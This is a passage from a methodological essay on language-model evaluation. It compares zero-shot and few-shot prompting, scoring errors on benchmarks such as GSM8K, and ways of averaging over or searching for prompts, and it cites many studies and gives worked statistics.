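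The overlap is weak evidence for a shared mechanism, because two models that work in unrelated ways would still tend to succeed on the easy tasks and fail on the hard ones. The choice of Flan-T5-large is another problem. Lu and colleagues picked it because examples didn't improve its scores, which they took to mean that it was too small for ordinary in-context learning, so it is odd to explain its success by the same mechanism. They could reply that instruction tuning had already given the model whatever examples would have added, but this experiment can't test that.

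Three members of the team, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), later ran a better-controlled comparison in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*. They instruction-tuned 90 models, starting from Llama 2 and Mistral, so each tuned model had the same pre-training as the base model it was compared with. They also trained some models to write their own examples before answering, then gave those examples to the base model. Across tasks, the tuned models' zero-shot scores correlated significantly with the base models' few-shot scores. On the BIG-bench tasks, which were unlike anything in the tuning data, no tuned model solved a task that the base model couldn't solve with examples.

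Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that pre-training data limits both kinds of model. Differences in task difficulty could again produce much of the correlation, but the tuned models solved no new BIG-bench tasks, which suggests that this amount of tuning added little ability. That result doesn't establish that the tuned models were using in-context learning to draw on abilities they already had from pre-training.

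The function-vector experiments provide more direct evidence about the mechanism, although they weren't designed to test this theory. Davidson and colleagues compared the 20 most important heads for instructions with the 20 most important for examples. Only seven were the same in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models, and only four in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models. Even four is far more than expected by chance, since the larger models have about a thousand heads each. The shared heads tended to be in later layers, where their activity was also more similar between the two kinds of prompt. The models thus seem to process instructions and examples with mostly separate heads at first and share more of the processing later, which doesn't fit the idea that an instruction simply activates the mechanism used for examples. A weaker version of the theory, in which only the later steps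 are shared, could still be right.

### Whether examples create an ability or reveal it

The analogy between examples and training assumes that examples add an ability. An alternative account comes from Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, who argue that a model uses the examples to infer a hidden concept they have in common. In simplified form, if $t$ ranges over the tasks a model might take the prompt to be asking for, the probability of an answer $y$ to a test item $x$ is

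$$P(y \mid \text{prompt}, x) = \sum_t P(t \mid \text{prompt})\, P(y \mid t, x).$$

The second factor is how the model performs each task, which it learned in training. Examples in the prompt change only the first factor, the model's estimate of which task it faces.

Suppose a model answers correctly with probability 0.9 if it interprets the prompt as intended and 0.1 if it doesn't. If an instruction alone leads to the intended interpretation with probability 0.5, the probability of a correct answer is 0.50. If adding five examples raises the probability of the intended interpretation to 0.95, the probability of a correct answer rises to 0.86. The examples add 36 percentage points without making the model better at the task itself. On this account, the few-shot score is the better measure of what pre-training taught, since the zero-shot score is low only because the instruction doesn't reliably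 convey which task is intended.

The later study supports this reading, perhaps more than the earlier argument does. If a base model given examples solves the same tasks that its tuned version solves without them, and pre-training sets the limit for both, then the five examples helped the base model use an ability it already had.

Examples can also teach a model something it didn't learn in pre-training. If the labels in the examples are swapped and a base model follows them, it is using a mapping that contradicts its training. Whether examples teach something new or reveal what the model already learned depends on the task, and a gain from zero-shot to few-shot prompting isn't enough to tell which happened.

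The ability to learn from a prompt is itself a capability that pre-training produced. A user who can supply five examples gets the benefit regardless of its source. If most of what large models can do depends on how people prompt them, better prompts might reveal abilities that nobody has seen yet, which would be a reason to raise estimates of what the models can do. Lu and colleagues reply that in-context learning improves predictably with model size and stays under the user's direction, so it isn't a source of sudden, hidden abilities. That addresses the concern about unexpected abilities, but it doesn't justify leaving in-context learning out of an estimate of what a model can do.

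### Conclusions that later models have overtaken

Lu and colleagues drew conclusions that went far beyond prompting. They wrote that language models lacked emergent reasoning abilities, and that this held for any model that hallucinates or needs careful prompting, including GPT-4, which they had not tested. In the policy article *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity*, Tayyar Madabushi concluded that there was no evidence of an imminent existential threat.

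Some of the publicity also went beyond the data. According to the University of Bath's *AI poses no existential threat to humanity*, the researchers had shown that models use in-context learning to answer questions about social situations. In the paper's results, GPT-3 did better than guessing on the social test when given no examples, though only by 38% to 34% in the hand-marked sample.

The models in the study date from 2023 or earlier, and later models do reason without examples. The GPT-3 base model did no better than the baseline on GSM8K in the zero-shot tests, while several small open models of 2026 solve more than three-quarters of the problems from an instruction alone. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) question whether the 2024 findings are still relevant to newer models. They cite a score of 87.7% on doctoral-level science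 questions for OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason before answering.

Defenders of implicit in-context learning could say that instruction-tuned models use it too. But if the theory can explain every zero-shot success of these models, it no longer implies any limit on what they can do, so the reassuring conclusions don't follow from it.

None of this settles how to test what pre-training taught. The newer scores come from models with extensive training after pre-training, so they don't show what the base models could do without examples. An evaluator can reject all of the 2024 paper's claims about reasoning and still accept that few-shot scores mix prior knowledge with adaptation.

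### Choosing a setting for the question

To find out what pre-training alone taught, an evaluator can test a base model without examples, using several formats that the model can continue naturally, and read a sample of its responses. A high score is good evidence of stored knowledge, but a low score is much weaker evidence of its absence, especially if many responses aren't answers. Instruction-tuned models are usually better at identifying the requested task, but their zero-shot scores include the effects of later training, and some models may have been trained more on the task than others.

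Measuring the ability to adapt requires a comparison between scores. Let $A_0$ be accuracy without examples, $A_r$ accuracy with randomly labelled examples, and $A_c$ accuracy with correctly labelled ones. Then

$$A_c - A_0 = (A_r - A_0) + (A_c - A_r).$$

The first bracket is the effect of everything the examples convey except which answer goes with which input. The second is the effect of correct pairings, which Min and colleagues found to be small on average. The second bracket is an imperfect measure of learning, since random labels can mislead a model that follows its examples closely. A test with an invented rule or swapped labels measures adaptation better.

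Someone deciding whether a model is good enough for a job, or whether it could do something dangerous, needs to know the model's best performance. They should therefore test it with whatever helps, including examples, a chain of thought and a prompt tuned on a development set. A zero-shot score could be far too low for this purpose, even if it measures stored knowledge perfectly.

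## Whether leaving out examples understates ability

A zero-shot score can be stable and still be far below what a model can do. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-3 175B scored 43.9% on AG News with no examples. With eight examples it averaged 79.1%, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points across five random sets of examples. The zero-shot score did not vary in this way, because there were no examples to change, but it was 35 points below the eight-example average.

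Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well GPT-3 sorts news stories once the task is clear, and takes 79.1% as the true figure. If a way of prompting is off by $b$ points on average and its scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, its typical error is

$$\sqrt{b^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

This is 2.6 points with a random set of eight examples and 35.2 points with the zero-shot prompt. Leaving out the examples removed a small variance but added a much larger bias.

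### GPT-3 with and without examples

AG News was not an unusual case. These are the accuracies of GPT-3 175B in percent, before and after contextual calibration, which uses an empty input to correct the model's bias towards certain answers:

| Task | Zero-shot | Zero-shot, calibrated | Eight-shot | Eight-shot, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 43.9 | 73.9 | 79.1 | 84.3 |
| DBPedia | 22.0 | 59.7 | 82.3 | 86.9 |
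| SST-2 | 71.6 | 75.8 | 95.6 | 95.3 |
| TREC | 47.4 | 57.4 | 45.6 | 66.9 |
| CB (inference) | 30.4 | 48.2 | 59.6 | 65.0 |
| RTE (inference) | 57.8 | 57.8 | 66.2 | 65.5 |
| LAMA (facts) | 23.5 | 30.1 | 63.8 | 63.6 |

Calibration raised the zero-shot score on AG News by 30 points without labelled data, so the original score was low largely because of label bias.

Label bias explains only part of the gain from examples. Eight examples raised the average score over the seven tasks by 28 points without calibration and by 18 points with it. The exception was TREC, where the uncalibrated score was slightly lower with eight examples than with none, although four examples raised it to 60.2%.

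The most extreme case is a task in which the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 had to copy the departure date out of a question about flights. It scored 4.0% with no examples and 97.9% with one. Calibration raised the zero-shot score only to 5.0%. A single example can't have taught the model what a date is, but it probably showed the model which words to copy and where to stop. That mattered because the scoring rule accepted only an exact match.

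### School mathematics on newer models

An instruction-tuned model can get that kind of information from an instruction. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested what examples add once the instruction is clear. They ran instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral families, with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, on the full test sets of GSM8K (1,319 problems) and MATH (5,000). Every prompt, with or without examples, included an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a frame.

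A scoring error made examples look more helpful on GSM8K than they were. Two common evaluation programs, OpenCompass and Open-Instruct, take the last number in a response as the answer, so a model that boxes the right answer and then mentions another number gets no credit. In one response that Cheng and colleagues print, the box contains the correct answer, 6, but the program recorded 12. This error affected prompts with examples less, because each worked solution ended with its boxed answer and the models copied the pattern.

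When Cheng and colleagues changed the program to read the number in the box, zero-shot accuracy on GSM8K rose above that of every few-shot setting. In that first comparison they corrected only the zero-shot scores, which was unfair to the few-shot ones, but in the main comparison they applied the new program to all of them. The main comparison covered seven ways of choosing eight examples, from random draws to methods that look for similar, varied or complex problems. On both datasets, few-shot accuracy was mostly level with or below zero-shot accuracy. In further tests with other numbers of examples, a few settings beat zero-shot prompting on GSM8K, but only by about 0.2 points.

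The errors of Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K show how much can change behind equal scores. It got 91 problems wrong in both conditions, 92 only without examples, and 91 only with eight examples. Accuracy was therefore 86.1% without examples and 86.2% with them, yet the examples changed the result on 183 problems, or nearly 14%. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is

$$\frac{\sqrt{92 + 91}}{1319} \approx 0.010,$$

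or 1 point. A true gain or loss of up to about 2 points could have gone unnoticed for this model, though nothing like the 35 points that GPT-3 lost on AG News.

Cheng and colleagues tested which parts of the examples mattered by replacing them with "xxx". They masked the questions first, then the worked reasoning too, and finally the closing phrase "So the answer is". GSM8K accuracy fell at each step and returned to the uncorrected zero-shot level once everything was masked. This test used the original scoring, which favors responses that end with the answer, so it can't show whether the examples improved the reasoning or just made the answers easier for the program to find. The corrected comparison suggests that they mainly made answers easier to find, because their advantage disappeared once the program could find the boxed answers.

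Cheng and colleagues ran a harsher test on Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters. They replaced half the words in the examples, scrambled them, or replaced them all. In most settings accuracy hardly changed, and the 72B model sometimes did slightly better with half the words replaced. The damaged prompts printed in the paper still contain the instruction to reason and box the answer, which may be why the models didn't need intact examples. Qwen2.5 7B also paid little attention to the examples while generating its answers, but this is weaker evidence, since a small attention weight can still influence the output.

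The examples may have been too easy for these models, so Cheng and colleagues tried solutions written by two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max. These usually worked better than ordinary examples, and six of the Qwen2.5-Max solutions raised Qwen2.5 72B above its zero-shot score on MATH. In most cases, though, the solutions did not improve on zero-shot prompting.

Some models did reason better with examples, even under the corrected scoring. Accuracy rose clearly for Llama 3.2 1B and for two older models, Llama 2 7B and the original Qwen 7B. It didn't rise for Qwen2.5 1.5B, which has about a fifth as many weights as Llama 2 7B, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. Cheng and colleagues suspect that newer models were trained on so many worked solutions that a few more add nothing. Their conclusion that examples mainly fix the format of the output applies to models that can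 already work through the problem.

### Examples that lower the score

Sometimes it is the few-shot score that understates ability. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, tested three models from 2024 on GSM8K: Mathstral, which its developer trained specifically for mathematics, and the more general Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They drew examples at random and averaged the results over ten runs. The table gives accuracy in percent, and for prompts with examples it shows the best result from any number between 1 and 16:

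| Prompt | Mathstral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 83.8 | 88.6 | 67.3 |
| Problem and "Let's think step by step" | 86.1 | 90.9 | 81.4 |
| Examples from the dataset | 74.2 | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| The model's own solutions as examples | 85.5 | 91.6 | 84.4 |

Mathstral scored almost 10 points lower when its prompt included the dataset's human-written solutions as examples. (Qwen2.5 lost only 1 point, although Pushkin and colleagues give 5 points in their text.) Solutions that Mathstral had written itself did not cause a similar drop, so the problem was the style of the examples, not their presence. Pushkin and colleagues describe a trade-off in which examples show the model how to reason but also distract it by making it imitate an unfamiliar style while it solves the problem.

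Llama 3.1 has the opposite weakness. Given only the problem, it sometimes wrote a wrong answer first and then tried to justify it. Adding one phrase raised its accuracy by 14 points, and with the longer instruction that Cheng and colleagues used, its accuracy was about 86%. These scores are all zero-shot, so a low zero-shot score may reflect a poor instruction rather than the lack of examples.

The choice of prompt also changes which model scores higher. Mathstral, which was built for mathematics, beats Llama 3.1 by 16.5 points when the prompt contains only the problem and by 4.7 points with the added phrase, but trails it by 6.1 points when the prompt includes examples from the dataset.

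Pushkin and colleagues also measured how much examples help a scoring program. Solutions in the GSM8K dataset mark the final answer with "####", and a simple program looks for this marker. They compared it with a second method, in which they asked the model to state its final answer as a single number. These are the results for Qwen2.5 7B with both methods applied to the same solutions:

| Examples | Accuracy by marker | Accuracy by asking the model |
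|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 86.9 |
| 2 | 14.7 | 85.8 |
| 4 | 52.8 | 87.6 |
| 8 | 72.9 | 86.4 |
| 16 | 81.1 | 84.5 |

The numbers in the middle column improve rapidly because the examples made the model more likely to write the marker, even though its arithmetic got slightly worse. With one example, the program found no valid answer in 96.5% of the responses.

The effect of examples also varies among models from 2026. In Manik and Wang's tests, examples raised some GSM8K scores and lowered others.

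### Labels that the model can't work out

Instruction-tuned models have seen a great deal of school mathematics in training, so examples add little to what they know about it. Examples can add more when the task is to predict laboratory measurements. *A Systematic Comparison of In-Context Learning Strategies for Peptide Property Prediction* (Zhao, Voinea and Mabesoone, 2026) tested models on predicting the properties of peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. The five tasks included predicting whether a peptide lowers surface tension, whether it assembles itself into larger structures, and how active it is against lung cancer.

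Three of the models, GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash and Gemma 4 31B, were ordinary language models. The other two, Jev 1.14 and GPT-6 Luna Decisions, return probabilities for a fixed list of labels instead of writing text. The prompts contained the whole training set for a task, between 120 and 328 labelled peptides, which is far more examples than few-shot prompts usually include.

The results are in macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and averages the F1 scores of all classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. A class's F1 score combines the share of its members that the model finds with the share of the model's predictions of that class that are right. Removing the correctly labelled examples lowered macro-F1 in all 25 combinations of model and task, by 0.223 on average, from about 0.63 to 0.41. Keeping the examples but making every label wrong lowered the average by 0.432,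 to about 0.20.

The peptide models did worse with wrongly labelled examples than with none in 22 of the 25 cases, so they were clearly using the labels. If the examples had only shown them what a peptide looks like and which answers were allowed, wrong labels would have been nearly as useful as right ones. GPT-J did benefit from wrongly labelled examples in the tests by Min and colleagues, but most of those tasks were familiar. XGBoost, a conventional machine-learning method fitted to the same peptides, performed about as well as the language models, which also suggests that the examples served as training data.

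This loss differs from GPT-3's loss on AG News. GPT-3 recovered most of its AG News accuracy without any labels, so its zero-shot score understated its ability. On the peptide task, no instruction can replace a few hundred measurements. A zero-shot score of 0.41 may be a fair estimate of the models' existing knowledge of peptides and still be far too low as an estimate of how useful they would be to a laboratory with its own data.

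The exact size of the loss is uncertain because each task had a single test set of 31 to 81 items. Memorised data may also have raised some scores. Zhao, Voinea and Mabesoone report that wrong labels did more damage on the surface-tension dataset, which appeared after the models' training had ended, than on the older, published datasets.

### Labels that depend on a convention

Many new tasks fall between school mathematics and peptides. In these tasks, the model understands the text well enough, but the people who wrote the guidelines chose the boundaries between labels.

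Zhou and Li (2026), in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, had models sort 300 patients' messages into self-care, a routine visit, urgent review and emergency. The guideline behind the labels had gone through six rounds of revision. These are the macro-F1 scores:

| Model | No examples | 4 examples | 12 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.374 | 0.422 | 0.475 |
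| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.375 | 0.351 | 0.464 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.385 | 0.444 | 0.437 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.362 | 0.332 | 0.404 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.350 | 0.342 | 0.370 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.260 | 0.246 | 0.286 |
| Average | 0.351 | 0.356 | 0.406 |

Four of the six models did worse with four examples than with none, but all six did better with twelve. The instruction already defined the labels and gave rules for deciding between them, so the examples conveyed something the written rules had not.

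Most scores have a 95% interval of about ±0.05, so the differences between individual models are unreliable. Zhou and Li also used one fixed set of examples, which may have suited some models better than others. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained the most, but it may have had an advantage because another Claude model drafted the labels for both the examples and the test messages before people revised them.

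*Standardizing Longitudinal Chest X-ray Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation* (Wang, Figueredo and colleagues, 2026) tests Qwen2.5 32B on two tasks. The first is to decide whether a sentence in a chest X-ray report compares the current scan with an earlier one. F1 was 87.5% with no examples, 91.8% with three and 88.4% with five. The second is to decide whether the sentence describes a condition as better, worse or unchanged, and F1 stayed between 86.2% and 86.4% regardless of the number of examples. "Better" and "worse" have plain meanings, but deciding whether "no larger pleural effusions" counts as a comparison requires a convention.

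The instruction could also convey much of that convention. With three examples in every prompt, adding a list of eight typical cue words, such as "remain" and "stable", raised F1 from 80.1 to 91.8, a larger gain than the examples gave. However, a list of only four words lowered F1 to 76.6.

### Six tasks on one model

The studies so far each chose a narrow subject. For breadth, Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o mini on six tasks with 200 test items each. The few-shot prompts were very long, with 100 to 300 fixed examples. Accuracy is in percent:

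| Task | No examples | 100 | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 54.5 | 62.5 | 60.5 | 58.5 |
| Logical fallacies | 78.0 | 81.5 | 85.0 | 80.0 |
| Following directions | 66.5 | 69.5 | 69.5 | 71.5 |
| Questions on a passage (BoolQ) | 90.0 | 88.5 | 88.5 | 88.0 |
| Social situations | 77.5 | 78.0 | 77.0 | 78.0 |
| Checking facts | 80.5 | 81.5 | 86.5 | 85.5 |
| Average | 74.5 | 76.9 | 77.8 | 76.9 |

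Leaving out the examples lowered scores by 2 to 3 points on average. The zero-shot prompt came first only on BoolQ, and by only three questions out of 200. Krazius and colleagues point out that each BoolQ question comes with the passage needed to answer it. Their significance tests compared the best setting on a task with the runner-up and found no significant differences, but these tests don't show whether prompts with examples do better overall than prompts without them.

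The mathematics row conflicts with the results on GSM8K, probably because the instruction limited the model's output to the letter of its answer. Examples may help a model more when it can't write out its reasoning, and letting it do so might have helped even more than the examples did.

Krazius and colleagues also gave the model only the five examples most similar to each question, chosen from a pool of 300. The model averaged 78.3%, slightly above the best result with hundreds of fixed examples. But this method gives an evaluator a different prompt for every test item.

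### What developers do and what users are told

According to Pushkin and colleagues, few-shot prompting with worked solutions from the dataset is still the standard way to test reasoning in many official model reports. They cite the 2024 reports on Mathstral and Qwen2.5. Mathstral's developer reported 77.1% on GSM8K. Pushkin and colleagues could not quite reproduce that figure with examples, but exceeded it by nearly 7 points without them. If they are right, the developer understated its model's ability, and methods that researchers compare with such a low baseline will look better than they are.

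Users of reasoning models have received the opposite advice. *Challenges in Ensuring AI Safety in DeepSeek-R1 Models* (2025), by researchers outside DeepSeek, tells users to avoid few-shot prompts with DeepSeek-R1 because examples make it worse at complex tasks. That effect is plausible given how DeepSeek trained the model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training it first on thousands of samples of a conversational thinking process, then with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. A few short solutions could distract a model that has its own way of reasoning as much as they distracted Mathstral.

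The advice is too broad for classification, though. *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1's accuracy at predicting the ratings of Amazon reviews on a five-level scale rose from 76.8% with no examples to 91.3% with 30. A model can't work out where reviewers draw the line between four stars and five by reasoning alone.

### Which models and tasks need examples

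The risk of understating ability is greatest with base models. They may not identify the task or the expected form of the answer, and both problems can lower a zero-shot score by tens of points, as they did for GPT-3. With an instruction-tuned model, a good instruction usually solves both problems. On mathematics and other tasks where such a model has already learned what counts as a right answer, leaving out the examples lowers the score only slightly and sometimes raises it.

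Instruction tuning doesn't help with information the model has never had. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists unfamiliar formats, specialised labelling schemes and ambiguous tasks as the cases where zero-shot prompting fails. An instruction can describe an unfamiliar format fairly easily. A labelling scheme is harder to put into words, as the triage results show, and if nobody has yet found the rule behind a set of measurements, an instruction can't state it. New tasks are more likely than standard benchmarks to involve labels that are hard or impossible to describe.

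The kind of task doesn't fully predict the effect of leaving out examples, because the effect varies between models on the same test. In one comparison in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026), Qwen2.5 7B scored 71.8% without examples and at least 87.0% in all five conditions with them. Llama 3.1 8B scored 93.6% without examples and at most 85.6% with them. Without examples, Llama scored 22 points higher than Qwen, though the two models are similar in size and age.

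An evaluator who suspects that a zero-shot score is too low can check it on a development set, by running every model with and without examples and reading some of the answers. This takes more labelled data than one might expect. If examples change the result on 14% of items, as they did for Llama 3.1 on GSM8K, the difference measured on 300 items has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.14}{300}} \approx 0.022,$$

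or 2.2 points. The check would reliably reveal a loss like GPT-3's, but it could easily miss one of 3 points, which is about what GPT-4o mini lost across the six tasks.

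## Averaging over prompts and equal fine-tuning

Checking a zero-shot score on a development set can reveal a problem but doesn't fix it. For a fairer comparison, an evaluator can average over many prompts, search for each model's best prompt, or fine-tune every model on the same data. These methods measure different things, and the resources they require vary widely.

### Averaging over many wordings

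In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to paraphrase the instructions for 25 tasks and removed the faulty paraphrases by hand, which left roughly 200 wordings per task. They ran up to 16 instruction-tuned models, each with at most 15 billion parameters, on 100 test items per wording.

To see whether the wordings ranked the models alike, they calculated Kendall's W, which is 1 if every wording gives the same ranking and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated. With this many wordings, W nearly equals the average rank correlation between pairs of wordings. It was between 0.27 and 0.54 on ten simple language exercises from LMentry, and between 0.63 and 0.87 on 15 tasks from BIG-bench Hard. The BIG-bench prompts also included an example of the answer format, which may have made the rankings agree more, though the tasks and the set of models differed too.

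Mizrahi and colleagues propose different summaries for different users. Developers presenting a new model should report its average over all wordings. Someone building a single application, who can fix the wording, should look at the maximum. For a product that has to handle many tasks, they suggest a combined score,

$$\text{max} \times \big(1 - (\text{max} - \text{average})\big),$$

which penalises a model whose best wording is far above its typical one. On a rhyming task, Falcon 7B scored 74% with its best wording but averaged 17%, so its combined score is 0.74 × 0.43, or 0.32. A model that scored 50% with every wording would get 0.50.

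The rhyming task also shows a limit of averaging. The model chooses between two words, so guessing would score 50%. An average of 17% suggests that the scoring script often found no valid answer, and averaging over more wordings doesn't fix a scoring rule that misses right answers.

The maximum score is partly luck, because it is the highest of many noisy scores. Suppose that 175 wordings all have a true accuracy of 50%, and that the evaluator tests each on a different set of 100 items. The highest score would be about 63%. Mizrahi and colleagues therefore advise testing the winning wording again on new items.

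An average can be surprisingly cheap. For four OpenAI models, Mizrahi and colleagues drew a random wording for each test item instead of running every wording on every item. They repeated this 20 times, but even one pass helps a great deal. In the earlier worked case, with two models at about 70%, 1,000 items and an interaction of 3 points, the gap between the models had a standard deviation of 4.7 points with one prompt and 2.4 with ten. If each item has its own randomly drawn prompt, the deviation is

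$$\sqrt{2 \times 1.45^2} \approx 2.1 \text{ points},$$

because the prompt effects average out over the items along with everything else. One pass of this kind is about as reliable as ten full runs. Both models should get the same pairs of item and prompt, so that the effects they share cancel.

Checking the paraphrases by hand turned out to be unnecessary. Between 10% and 16% of them were faulty, but removing these hardly changed the models' rankings by average or maximum score.

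### Estimating the whole distribution

One pass with mixed prompts gives an average score but doesn't show how far the score would fall with an unlucky prompt. FormatSpread searches for the highest and lowest scores across prompt formats. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PromptEval, which estimates the score of every template in a given pool from a small share of the evaluations needed to test them all.

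With 100 templates and 250 items, a full table of results has 25,000 cells. PromptEval fills in a few hundred of them and predicts the rest. It spreads the tests evenly, so that each template sees about the same number of items and each item about the same number of templates. Then it fits a model from educational testing, where $\theta_i$ is how well template $i$ works and $b_j$ is how hard item $j$ is:

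$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - b_j)}}.$$

A template with $\theta = 1$ has a 73% chance of success on an item with $b = 0$ and a 27% chance on one with $b = 2$. The estimated accuracy of a template over $J$ items combines the results that the evaluator has with predictions $\hat{p}_{ij}$ for the others:

$$\hat{S}_i = \frac{1}{J}\Big(\sum_{j \text{ tested}} Y_{ij} + \sum_{j \text{ untested}} \hat{p}_{ij}\Big),$$

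where $Y_{ij}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Sorting these estimates gives the distribution.

The model matters because each template gets few tests. With 200 evaluations and 100 templates, each template is tested on two items, so its raw score can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. PromptEval can adjust for hard items because other templates were tested on them too. Its better versions also use features of the template, such as whether it contains colons or dashes, so that results from one template help estimate the scores of similar ones.

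Polo and colleagues tested this on three benchmarks for which they had complete results. The estimated median was usually accurate with 200 evaluations, about 1% of the table on MMLU and BIG-bench Hard. The 5th and 95th percentiles needed more evaluations. The researchers compare the 95th percentile to what an expert prompt writer would achieve, and the 5th to what an inexperienced user might get. The method gave good estimates overall with as many evaluations as two to four ordinary single-prompt runs.

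The formula assumes that a good template is good for every item. Sadrieh's results contradict this, which means many of its individual predictions must be wrong. These errors should mostly cancel in a template's average, but they are a reason to use more than the minimum number of evaluations.

The complete MMLU results also show that the choice of prompt matters more for a single subject than for an average over many. Polo and colleagues ran 15 open models with 100 templates each. Averaged over all 57 subjects, the scores varied little between templates, and Llama 3 70B Instruct came first with every template. Within a single subject, the gap between a model's best and worst templates averaged about 10 points for most models. A new classification task is more like a single subject, so it is worth testing with many prompts.

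Polo and colleagues leave open which prompts belong in the pool. This is a serious gap, because an average over 100 nearly identical templates can look precise without representing the prompts people would write.

Later work has concentrated on how many prompts to use and what to report. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many resampled prompts a meaningful result requires. It applies this method to five leading models of the time and reports that even GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were substantially sensitive to the prompt. If scores have a standard deviation of 3 points across prompts, the usual formula for a mean gives about $(1.96 \times 3)^2 \approx 35$ prompts to estimate one model's average to within 1 point with 95% confidence.

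*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) recommends reporting strict accuracy, expected accuracy across paraphrases, and best-case accuracy, which it calls latent capability. If strict accuracy requires a right answer under every paraphrase and best-case accuracy requires only one right answer, neither suits tasks with few labels. With ten paraphrases, a model that guessed at random between two labels for each paraphrase would have a best-case accuracy of 99.9%.

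Using several prompts also helps when a language model acts as the judge. When Polo and colleagues gave a GPT-4o mini judge 100 different instructions, the ranking of four similar models changed under 36% of the instructions. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also found that paraphrasing a judge's instructions could reverse rankings, and that combining verdicts from several versions of the instructions made the results considerably more robust.

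### Combining answers instead of scores

Averaging scores leaves the model's answers as they are. Voronov and colleagues propose template ensembles, which combine the answers themselves. The evaluator puts each test item into several templates, averages the model's predictions, and scores only the combined answer. With $T$ templates, the probability of label $c$ for input $x$ could be

$$\bar{p}(c \mid x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t(c \mid x).$$

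Averaging over $T$ templates needs no labelled data, since the templates can be drawn at random. Voronov and colleagues report that it raised average accuracy and made the results depend less on which templates they drew. However, both users and evaluators must run the model $T$ times per item.

Evaluating an ensemble measures a different system from the one most people use. Suppose that on a two-way task, model A gets the same 70% of items right with every template, while model B gets 68% right with each template and its errors are independent across templates. A majority vote over three templates leaves A at 70% and raises B to 76%. The ensemble ranks B first, although A is better with any single template, so the ranking is right only for someone who will deploy the ensemble. An ensemble also can't remove a bias that all its templates share, such as a preference for a common label word.

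### Searching for each model's best prompt

Someone who will tune the prompt before using a model wants to know the model's best attainable performance. Finding it requires a separate prompt search for each model, because good prompts rarely transfer between models.

For the order of examples, *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* proposes a search without extra labels. The model first reads the examples in each of the 24 possible orders and continues the text, which produces new invented cases. The search discards the invented labels, which may be wrong, and pools the inputs into a probing set. It then classifies this set with every order and looks at the answers. If $p_m^v$ is the share of the probing set to which the model gives label $v$ under order $m$, the global entropy is

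$$\text{GlobalE}_m = -\sum_v p_m^v \log p_m^v.$$

With two labels, an order that splits the answers 90 to 10 has an entropy of 0.33, and one that splits them evenly has the maximum, 0.69. The search prefers orders with high entropy because most failing orders gave nearly everything the same label. A second measure, local entropy, averages the entropy of the model's label probabilities over the $|D|$ inputs in the probing set,

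$$\text{LocalE}_m = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_i \sum_v p_{i,m}^v \log p_{i,m}^v,$$

where $p_{i,m}^v$ is the probability of label $v$ for input $i$. This penalises orders that make the model very confident about everything.

The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column shows what selection by the true labels achieved:

| Model and task | All orders | Chosen by GlobalE | Chosen by true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
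| GPT-2 0.8B, SST-2 | 74.5 | 84.8 | 88.9 |
| GPT-2 1.5B, SST-2 | 66.8 | 81.8 | 86.1 |
| GPT-2 1.5B, AG News | 77.6 | 83.9 | 86.1 |
| GPT-3 2.7B, SST-2 | 78.0 | 80.2 | 89.8 |
| GPT-2 0.1B, TREC | 49.2 | 46.1 | 58.1 |

Across all tasks and models, the relative improvement averaged 13%. However, global entropy relies on the classes being about equally common. If only 5% of messages are emergencies, an order that makes the model label half of them as emergencies gets the best score. A model that answers at random also has high entropy.

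A labelled development set avoids these assumptions. Li and colleagues tried up to 128 random orders, kept the one with the highest accuracy on the development set, and tested it on 500 other items. On classification tasks, 16 to 32 orders were enough to reach over 98% of the accuracy of the best order, which they identified from the test labels. Generation tasks needed 64 to 100 orders to reach 95%. About 250 development items were enough for both. An order that worked well on GSM8K was no better than average on MATH, and vice versa, so each new task needs its own search.

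The 98% is less impressive than it sounds. If accuracy across orders averages 80% with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 128 orders would score about 85%, and an order picked at random would reach 94% of that on average.

Prompt search can be much more efficient with well-chosen development items. *Select Smarter, Not More* (2026) favours items on which the leading prompts produce different results, since items the model gets right with every prompt can't separate them. Its search found more specific prompts. On a task about following directions, the winning prompt instructed the model to update its coordinates according to the direction it was facing, which is a complete method for solving the problem. The model's score with this prompt therefore partly reflects the method it was given.

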